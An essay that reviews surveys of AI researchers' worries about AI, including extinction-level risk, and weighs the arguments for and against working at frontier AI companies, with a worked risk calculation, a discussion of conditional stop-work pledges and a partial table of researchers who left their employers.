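AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. The title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that researchers' expected dates for advanced AI moved closer again.

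### The greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) doubted that asking researchers for forecasts was the right approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they wanted to find out what researchers cared about, including worries nobody had thought to list.

The survey team collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 complete responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. Respondents came from 92 countries, but the survey was available only in English.

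One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 written answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam described spending a summer reading them. The team tried software that sorts text by topic, but found it unhelpful and instead grouped the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

No single worry dominated, and the largest category, malicious use (intentional harm), accounted for only 10.6% of respondents. What the team called "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use without intent to harm, was second at 9.9%. Misinformation accounted for 8.8% and the effect on jobs for 7.1%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth at 3.4%, or about 126 people, below hype about AI at 5.1%.

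The low figure depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If these all count as fear of losing control, adding them to existential risk gives at most 10%, since some answers may appear in more than one category. The combined fear would then be about as common as fear of malicious use. But the team's own grouping of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use came to nearly 25%, so worries about what people do with AI would still be much more common.

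Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. Yet researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers to differ markedly from the public, and found that the two groups differed much more about the benefits than about the dangers.

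A survey by Bao and colleagues, which the UCL team summarises, similarly found that 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. In the same survey, 9.5% of the scientists were sceptical of AI, compared with 25.3% of the public. This ambivalence may help explain why worried researchers often keep working in the field, since they expect to cause some good as well as some harm.

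The UCL team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to put existential risk first (5% against 1%) and less likely to put hype first (2% against 10%).

### How the two results fit together

The two surveys had different respondents, but both recruited researchers who had published AI papers, so it is fair to ask whether the same people could have given both sets of answers.

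The same researchers could give both sets of answers. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity and be almost certain that criminals will use it to defraud people. This researcher would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction, but might well name fraud if UCL asked for a single greatest worry, because fraud is more likely and has already begun. A thousand such researchers could produce a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey and no mentions of extinction in UCL's.

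A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could also be among the 87% who judge AI's benefits to be at least as large as its risks. That researcher may expect AI to bring better medicine and cheaper energy if extinction is avoided, and many people would weigh the benefits and risks the same way.

Worries can also be ranked by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability. By this measure, a 5% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 400 million deaths, which is far worse than any amount of fraud. If most researchers ranked their worries this way and meant their estimates literally, extinction should have come first in the UCL survey by a wide margin. It did not, so either they don't rank their worries this way or they don't hold the estimates very firmly.

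Both are probably true to some extent. The 5% question had no time limit, and people tend to worry less about events that may be a century away. Respondents who had never estimated the chance before the survey may also have given a low round number just to concede that extinction is possible. Answers of 10% or more are harder to explain away. At least 38% of the 2023 sample gave such answers, and more than 3.4% of a similar group would probably put extinction first if they took those numbers seriously.

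The UCL result is also limited because it comes from a question about researchers' greatest worry, which gives no information about their other worries. Karanam's answer to whether researchers are concerned about an existential threat, "Our survey suggests not", therefore goes too far. Many who wrote about criminals or jobs may also have been concerned about extinction, and some who wrote about malicious use may have had an engineered pandemic in mind. Few described a particular case, as Karanam noted, so there is no way to tell.

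### The dispute over method

The most common complaint about the AI Impacts surveys is that the questions lead respondents towards catastrophe. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who declined to take part after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that machines could outperform people at every task. The article also criticised the project's funding.

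The objection is fair for questions that assume such machines will exist, because someone who thinks they are impossible can't sensibly answer questions about their effects. But the question behind the 5% median was only about "future AI advances", so a sceptic could answer zero.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. In their view, AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and a single number hides how uncertain they are and how much they disagree. They also point out that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their criticism of how journalists use the median is fair, but it is less fair to the survey, since Grace and colleagues reported how widely the answers varied and how many people gave high probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes.

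Some critics also argued that the extinction figure rested on only part of the sample. AI Impacts replied that everyone who completed the survey answered two of its four questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and that the answers to all four were similar. AI Impacts therefore considers it well established that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of such an outcome. This reply addresses the complaint about numbers but not Dietterich's, because all four questions prompt people to think about extinction, and agreement among them can't show what the same people would say if nobody had raised the subject. The UCL survey partly addresses that problem.

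The other dispute is about who responds. AI Impacts heard from 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 people it invited, or about one in seven. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most of the groups its researchers compared responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it can only rule out biases related to traits the researchers could observe in people who did not reply, and they could not observe how much those people feared AI.

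UCL's response rate was even lower. The team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

A moderate difference in response rates can change a small percentage a lot. Suppose 2% of all researchers regard extinction as their greatest worry. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, about 4% of replies would mention extinction. If they were half as likely, about 1% would. Nobody knows which way the bias goes. Dietterich, a sceptic, refused to take part, but a worried researcher might also ignore a long questionnaire from a university.

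The audience at a public event about AI existential risk at Harvard University was an extreme case of self-selection. Beforehand, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the figure for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the nature of the audience as one likely reason, along with the passage of more than two years and a change to the question, which now specified that AI advances would be "unimpeded".

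*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring as general weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring means that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen or heard. One remedy the review describes is to question the same experts repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. If the panel's estimates rise, its members must have changed their minds, whereas a rise between surveys with new samples might only reflect the different people in them. Questioning the same experts repeatedly does not remove the bias in who agreed to join the panel.

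### Academics, company staff and safety researchers

None of these surveys is a good guide to opinion inside frontier AI companies. AI Impacts and UCL both found their respondents through published papers, but staff at frontier companies may not publish their most important work. UCL's industry respondents could also work for any kind of firm.

Company staff and academics in the UCL sample gave similar answers, and about the same share of each group put existential risk first. Company staff were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry. Hardly any company staff named the environment, compared with 2% of people at universities and research organisations.

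Interviews show a larger difference, at least on automated AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews with leading researchers from August and September 2025. They came from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

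The interviewees most often feared that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view. Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the systems best at programming and research for their own use, leaving the public with little idea of what the most capable systems could do. Interviewees also disagreed about remedies, and some warned that certain measures might be worse than the problem.

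Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The newsletter The Attack Surface reported, based on interviews, that discussions of self-improving AI regularly reach lead researchers and chief executives at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The topic comes up less often in universities and meets more doubt there, but interest is growing. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, held a workshop on self-improving AI in 2026.

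Comparing 20 out of 25 with UCL's 3.4% doesn't show that leading researchers are far more frightened than the rest of the field. The interviews were about automated AI research, so every participant had that danger in mind, and 25 people selected for their prominence can't represent a field of many thousands. The interviews are more useful for showing what informed people on both sides think and where they disagree.

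The difference between companies and universities also complicates one of the UCL team's conclusions. The team argues that its results support "distance lends enchantment", an idea from the sociology of science which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. But staff at frontier companies work most closely with the newest systems, and they seem more confident than academics that AI will soon improve itself.

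There are several possible reasons for that. Company researchers use models that outsiders haven't seen, and may notice their own work speeding up. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. And a company raising money benefits when its staff believe it is close to a breakthrough. The interviews can't separate these explanations, which may all be partly right.

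Safety researchers and people who lead safety organisations give the highest risk estimates of any professional group. In a February 2026 survey of attendees before the Summit on Existential Security, the 59 who allowed the organisers to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033.

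That is five times the median in the 2023 survey of AI authors, even though the safety leaders' question covered only the rest of this century and the survey's had no time limit. The later date may explain part of the difference, because AI had advanced a great deal by then. Selection probably explains more. People who think AI is unlikely to cause a disaster seldom devote their careers to preventing one. The 59 safety leaders also attended the same summit, so they may share more views than most people in the safety community.

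In one survey of AI experts, many people who were highly skilled in machine learning had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and this seemed to affect how they judged the risk. They might worry more if they read more about it, but their lack of concern may have come first, since people also tend not to read about subjects they find implausible.

Even before ChatGPT appeared, when few members of the public had used a chatbot like today's, some specialists in the underlying technology thought AI could plausibly lead to catastrophe. In a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 36% agreed that a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war was a plausible consequence of AI, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). "Plausible" is a weak word, however, and a person could agree while thinking the chance well below 5%.

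### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to put existential risk first, but they were also much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These may not be the same people, since only 5% of the group put existential risk first. Even so, the result suggests that belief in powerful AI doesn't necessarily lead to support for a pause.

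Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey were divided over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority. These views are easy to combine because more safety research requires almost nobody to give anything up, while a slowdown would clearly disadvantage some people, including many of the respondents.

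In an AAAI survey of 475 members, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, 77% preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The survey also found that 76% thought simply scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which may explain why many respondents felt no great urgency. The Pew Research Center's survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they were more optimistic about AI than the American public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

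Opinion may since have moved towards a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the 2023 question was broader, covering the pace of AI progress in general, so the two results don't measure a trend. For example, a researcher might want frontier companies to slow down and hospitals to adopt existing AI faster.

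In July 2026, 1,171 staff at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatures show that a substantial number of employees hold this view, but they can't show what share of all employees do.

Dates matter especially for questions about pace. The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but its respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Even the 2025 interviews took place almost a year before companies disclosed the 2026 test incidents.

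Newer evidence could shift researchers' fears in different directions. A researcher who doubted that AI would become powerful might now be more afraid, while one who expected early systems to be uncontrollable might be less afraid after seeing them behave better than expected. Only surveying the same people again would show how many had changed their minds, and in which direction.

### The missing question

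Almost all of these studies measure what researchers fear or what policies they prefer. They seldom record whether anyone has left a job, turned one down or changed research area because of those views. The British survey of technology workers that Belfield cited is an exception, but it did not establish which harms concerned the people who left. Other surveys cover narrower decisions, such as whether to accept military work or abandon a system.

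Researchers' fears are a poor guide to whether they withdraw from AI development. At least 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction, yet all of them had recently published AI research. Some may have worked on safety or on systems they considered harmless, and others may have thought that leaving would make no difference, but the survey data can't distinguish these groups.

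Two-thirds of respondents to UCL's survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Someone who accepts that has a reason to refuse harmful work, but UCL didn't ask whether anyone had done so.

Surveys also tend to find respondents through lists of recent authors, so they eventually miss researchers who stop publishing out of fear. If many worried researchers left the field, the average fear among those who remained could fall, and a later survey might suggest that researchers had become less worried. The effect is probably small, since few people are known to have left for this reason, but nobody has measured it.

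A better survey would include former researchers and ask everyone what they had done, which harm had led them to do it and what would have changed their minds. It would also ask what they would do if they did not have to act alone. A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, observes that many researchers are concerned about the race to build more capable AI but continue to advance it. It suggests a conditional pledge, in which researchers at frontier companies would promise to stop work if certain conditions were met, and asks whether they would accept any version of it.

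## The reasoning for leaving and for staying

Researchers who agree about how dangerous AI is can still make opposite choices. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. When he announced the move, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thought no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Jacob Coxon, who had much the same fear, left Anthropic less than a year later.

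Researchers deciding whether to leave or stay disagree mainly about the effect of one person's work. They have to judge how much their work adds to the danger, who would do it if they didn't, and whether they could do something more useful elsewhere. Some also believe that certain work is wrong whatever its results, and these judgements matter much less to them.

### Reasons to leave

The simplest reason to leave a frontier AI company is that nearly every job there, even in marketing or fundraising, helps it build more capable systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, calls this argument "very powerful" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It therefore advises against work that mainly speeds up progress, though it allows exceptions.

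One objection is that slower progress now could mean faster progress later. If companies kept buying chips while research stalled, researchers could apply a later discovery to a huge stock of chips at once, and AI could improve suddenly, before anyone had studied the intermediate systems. This may be a good reason to design an industry-wide slowdown carefully, but it is hardly a reason for one person to stay, because no single departure would slow the industry enough to cause such a sudden improvement.

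Extra time also seems more valuable than before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, speeding up progress does more harm now than it did in 2023, including when Anthropic does it.

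Other people leave because they think the work is wrong, whoever does it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but needs a job, gets an offer from a laboratory that works on them. If he refuses, the post will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out people's special responsibility for what they do themselves.

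The obvious objection to George's refusal is that it keeps his conscience clean but means the weapons are developed sooner. His defenders can answer that hardly anyone accepts "someone else would have done it" as an excuse for fraud. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it anyway.

It is less clear that AI researchers are in George's position. He would be helping to make something designed to kill, while they intend no harm but expose other people to a risk. Carlsmith believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, but that it can be right for some people to work on safety at one of these companies.

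Leaving can also free a person to speak, although until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith arranged with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He still expected subtler pressures, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

People who leave lose access to the newest models, and within months they may know little more than other outsiders. This is a serious loss because companies disclose so little. Benton (2026) warned in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. But some people who leave can regain inside access. Benton left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI companies' systems, and Anthropic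 has since begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.

A resignation can also signal that the danger is serious. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* raises the concern that people outside the industry may assume the danger can't be very great if those who know the technology best keep working on it. Someone who gives up a well-paid job is also harder to accuse of exaggerating. But a person can resign from a company only once, and might do better to wait for clearer evidence. That evidence may never be clear enough to convince everyone, however, and if it ever is, a warning may by then be of little use.

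### The race argument

In Amodei's version of the race argument, a careful developer that stopped would either deprive humanity of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Carlsmith thinks the benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that only the prospect of someone else building it could justify the risk.

Amodei also thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. As an example of this kind of influence, 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on managing the risks of more capable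 models, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year.

The race argument works only if rivals are likely to build dangerous AI whatever the careful developer does. The careful developer must also remove more risk than it adds by competing, and it must remain careful when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

The belief that rivals will keep going can make itself true, because every company can cite the others as its reason to continue. Coxon described people at Anthropic as "locked in a race" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Carlsmith answers that some developers seem determined to go ahead even if everyone else agrees to stop. A careful company that stopped could not expect those developers to follow.

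It is much harder to tell whether a careful company makes the race worse. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, blames Anthropic for significantly accelerating the field, partly because its models helped Chinese developers, who could train their own on the outputs, and partly because it put pressure on OpenAI and Google. Carlsmith thought the industry would look worse without Anthropic, but he recognized that this comparison is weak because nobody knows what Anthropic's staff would have done instead.

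The evidence on whether Anthropic has stayed careful is mixed. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. Amodei still says the company would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders have no way to hold it to that. Zarkesh, however, credits Anthropic with recently delaying its next major training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, sacrifices that its competitors had not promised to match.

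Zarkesh's more interesting criticism is that the race argument, which justifies a company's speed by distrust of its rivals, gives its staff a reason to keep distrusting them. The better OpenAI's intentions look, the harder it is for someone at Anthropic to defend their own work. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The argument could still be correct, but it is sensible to ask for better evidence before accepting it.

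Even if rivals would not stop on their own, that does not justify a company continuing to build before anyone has tried to reach an agreement with them. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

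Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He believes careful developers can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. The race argument is therefore much more persuasive to people who think alignment can be solved soon. Even Amodei no longer uses it to defend developing AI at full speed, and wants governments and companies to slow down together.

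### Replaceability

The race argument is about companies, but individuals often reason similarly that leaving their own jobs would change little if someone else would do the same work. A reader commenting on *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) argued that a worried researcher who quits will make way for someone who cares even less about alignment, so the effect of quitting is "somewhere between net negative and net zero".

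80,000 Hours doesn't find the argument that someone else would take the job anyway very convincing. Companies try to hire the best candidate, so the next one would probably do the work less well, which is good if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent. If so, an extra researcher adds to the total amount of work done.

Another argument for working in AI development is that one person adds little to such a large field. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only a six-thousandth. The adviser thought the skills and contacts gained would be worth more to safety later.

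But researchers at a frontier company, with its models and computing power, probably contribute far more than the average conference author. And a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose all capabilities research together raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A six-thousandth of that would be about one chance in 600,000, or around 13,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it entirely.

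The race argument is also hard to reconcile with the replaceability argument. A capabilities researcher can help keep the careful company ahead only if their work makes a difference, and it doesn't if somebody else would do it anyway. Each argument could be true of some people, but someone who relies on both should be asked which one they believe.

### Influence and research from inside

80,000 Hours suggests that worried employees can become part of a company's "conscience" and try to change its decisions by discussing risks with colleagues, organising complaints, or even blowing the whistle or resigning. It expects that such protests often won't make a difference and could backfire, so it treats this influence as a bonus rather than a main reason to take a job. It also advises employees to do their jobs well, because criticism from high performers counts for more. This is awkward for capabilities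 researchers, who gain influence by being good at the work that worries them.

The hope that employees can change a company from within has already been tested to some extent. Several senior safety employees left OpenAI in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved their team. Employees who complain often may also lose the goodwill they need to be heard, and recent recruits are unlikely to know about the most sensitive decisions. Employees may have less influence on the company than it has on them. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues could change a person's views through social influence alone, and Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this only after leaving.

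The best reply is that a small chance of influencing a decision can be worth having when the decision is important enough. If a company discovers that a model is dangerous, it would help to have people there who understand the evidence and are willing to speak up. This is a good reason to stay only for people who are likely to be senior enough to know about the problem and who could still bring themselves to object.

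Safety researchers have a stronger case for staying than most of their colleagues. Inside a company, they may have better models, more computing power, and easier access to the people who would put their findings into practice. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are probably among the most useful anywhere, even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous.

By contrast, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against doing this research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can use alignment techniques to turn more capable systems into products, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building those abilities. Competition can also push safety work towards whatever the business needs.

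80,000 Hours accepts that some safety work may also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does. This makes it hard to give general advice about "safety jobs". Work on a test that could lead a company to delay a model is easier to defend than work on a technique that mainly makes the model more pleasant to use.

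Some critics go further and call safety teams window-dressing, arguing that respected safety researchers make a company look responsible to politicians, the public and potential recruits while it builds dangerous systems as fast as before. Carlsmith accepted that joining Anthropic might suggest more approval than he felt, and he published his disagreements with the company partly to prevent that. This probably helped with people who read his long explanation, but many others will have noticed only that a philosopher known for writing about AI risk had joined an AI company.

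Employees can reduce this problem by disagreeing in public, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did. Their example weakens the claim that anyone who stays silently supports the company. But public disagreement doesn't help much if the company can cite employees' freedom to disagree as further proof that it is responsible.

### A worked calculation

A simple sum shows how these judgements combine. Take a researcher who does both capabilities work and safety work, and measure risk in small units, such as one-in-a-million chances of a catastrophe. The sum needs five estimates:

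- *c* is the risk that the person's capabilities work adds.
- *r* is the share of that risk a replacement would add anyway.
- *b* is the risk that the person's safety work removes.
- *k* is the share of that reduction a replacement would achieve.
- *a* is the risk the person could remove by working outside the company.

If the person stays, the job adds *c* and removes *b*, so its total effect on risk is *c − b*. If the person leaves, the replacement adds *rc* and removes *kb*, and the person removes *a* from outside. The total is then *rc − kb − a*. Leaving gives the lower total if

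*c(1 − r) + a > b(1 − k)*.

Choosing between leaving and staying means comparing the harm that leaving prevents, plus the good the person would do elsewhere, with the safety work that nobody else would do if they left.

Suppose *c* = 4, *r* = 0.9, *b* = 2 and *a* = 0.3. These numbers are invented, and only *k* differs between the two cases below.

| | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from leaving, *c(1 − r) + a* | 0.7 | 0.7 |
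| Safety work lost, *b(1 − k)* | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total risk if the person stays | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total risk if the person leaves | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Lower-risk choice | Stay | Leave |

The answer changes when *k* passes 0.65. Two colleagues could agree about everything else and still make opposite choices because one expects a replacement to do 60% of the safety work and the other 70%. Hardly anyone could estimate the figure that precisely. The result is also sensitive to *r*. With *k* at 0.5, leaving becomes the better choice if a replacement would add less than 82.5% of the capabilities risk, instead of 90%.

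For someone who does no safety work, *b* is zero, and the calculation favours leaving unless a replacement would do more harm, making *r* greater than 1. Grace's commenter was claiming that a replacement would. If *r* were 1.1, the left side would be −0.1 and staying would be slightly better. The race argument would instead make *c* negative, because it implies that helping a careful company stay ahead reduces risk.

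For someone who does only safety work, *c* is zero and the question is whether *a* is greater than *b(1 − k)*. Outside evaluators can do more when companies give them better access, which raises *a*. If other companies follow Anthropic's experiment with such access, one of the best arguments for staying will weaken.

### What the calculation leaves out

When *k* is 0.5, the sum favours staying even though the person's own work adds twice as much risk as it removes. George faced the same situation. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part in dangerous work can accept every number in the table and still leave. Most people would probably do slightly harmful work to prevent much greater harm, but would refuse if their own part in the harm became too large.

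The people making the estimates also have a personal interest in the answer. Employees who stay keep their salary, shares, status and daily contact with colleagues they like. This can matter even if none of them lies, because a slightly low guess for *k* is enough. 80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to keep friends elsewhere and stay financially able to quit, so that they can judge their work more freely.

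People outside the companies have interests too. Someone who has given up a valuable job will not want to learn that leaving was a mistake. Even 80,000 Hours is not entirely independent. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

Effects on colleagues are also missing. A departure might make other safety researchers less confident and easier to overrule, or it might prompt them to demand changes they had only discussed in private. In the second case in the table, leaving is better by 0.3 units of risk, so the two choices would be equal if the person's presence helped colleagues remove another 0.3 units. Such effects are hard to predict, but they could easily be larger than those of the person's own research.

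The calculation also treats the decision as final. A researcher who stays can still leave next year but may be unable to return after leaving, which is a reason to stay when the two options look about equal. However, salaries, friendships and unsold shares can make leaving harder each year. A plan to leave later is of little use unless the researcher has some idea of what would trigger it.

### Why many departures differ from one

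How easily a large company can replace researchers who leave depends on how many leave at once. It can usually cover for one, but it would struggle to replace a hundred, because few people have the right skills and its competitors would be trying to hire the same ones.

In the same invented example, the company loses 0.4 units of harmful capabilities work when one person leaves and *r* is 0.9. If a hundred similar people left together and *r* fell to 0.5, each departure would prevent 2 units, five times as much. Safety staff would also be harder to replace, so suppose that *k* fell from 0.5 to 0.25. For each person, the gain from leaving would then be 2.3 and the safety work lost would be 1.5. Leaving could therefore be the right choice for each person only if the others left too.

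A company that slows down alone may also gain little time. Anthropic delayed one large training run by six weeks while the rest of its research continued. Lifland's model suggests that such a delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but still small. If a leading company gains so little, a single employee can expect to gain far less. Joint action by companies is also difficult because, as Benton points out, rivals that agreed to restrain themselves could currently face legal action under competition law.

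There may be enough worried employees to make a difference. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,300 signatures by September 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But signing a letter is much easier than stopping work, and each signer who considers stopping still has to guess what the others would do.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is meant to remove the guesswork about whether others would stop too. Each person promises to stop only if enough others make the same promise. This lets people say they would stop as part of a large group before that group exists, without having to stop alone.

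*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* gives possible wording for a pledge. If at least *N* employees of each frontier AI company signed, every signer would stop work on making models more capable for at least *K* months. They could do this without resigning, by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out, or doing only safety research at work. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

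Signers of the pledge would use their real names and prove where they worked, but a secure website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies. Even a pledge that fell short could show how many researchers were prepared to risk something. If hardly anyone signed, the public would learn that it couldn't rely on researchers to slow the industry. Companies could also present a low number as evidence that their staff were not very worried.

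The pledge would most help people who are afraid of acting alone. It would have much less effect on people who want everyone else to stop while they carry on, because they have no reason to sign. Even a signer might be tempted to keep working once hundreds of others had stopped. Publishing the names would put some pressure on signers to keep their word, but nothing in the proposal could force them to.

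The requirement to reach *N* at every company is another weakness. The suggested list has seven companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 21%. Success at one company might encourage people at another, so the chance could be higher. But researchers in China may face consequences worse than losing their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the pledge easier to complete, but researchers at the other companies could then use the race argument again.

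Signers would also have to trust the website. A leak before the pledge took effect would expose them to their employers without the protection of numbers, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to verify where someone works. Foreign employees in the United States could also lose their immigration status, since someone on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

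Even a successful pledge might not slow the industry for long. One reader of the proposal estimated that developers they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need some of those developers to take part. A short pause could still give governments time to act if they were ready.

The pledge depends above all on companies needing their researchers. The reader also raised the possibility that progress depends more on computing power and data than on people, in which case a walkout would achieve little. Automated AI research would weaken the pledge further, because a company might use its models to replace the researchers who had stopped. The researchers with the most reason to fear this automation may therefore have only a short time in which stopping work together could prevent it.

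## Departures over loss of control and the race between companies

Most people who have left AI companies because they feared a loss of control have left alone or in small groups. Many of the best known worked at OpenAI, including the staff who founded Anthropic. In 2026, some of Anthropic's own staff resigned publicly.

| Who left, and when | Role | What they expected | What prompted the decision | What they said of the employer | What they did next |
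|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Research, safety and policy leaders | Ever more capable models that would need more than scale to be safe | A different vision of how to build AI | Little at the time | Founded Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Vice-president and engineering fellow | AI smarter than people, much sooner than he had thought | A change of mind about timing, and his age | It had acted very responsibly | Spoke publicly about the risks |
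| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | Alignment researcher | Human-level AI, perhaps within three years | Lost faith in the company's judgement | It resembled the builders of the Titanic | Testified to the US Senate |
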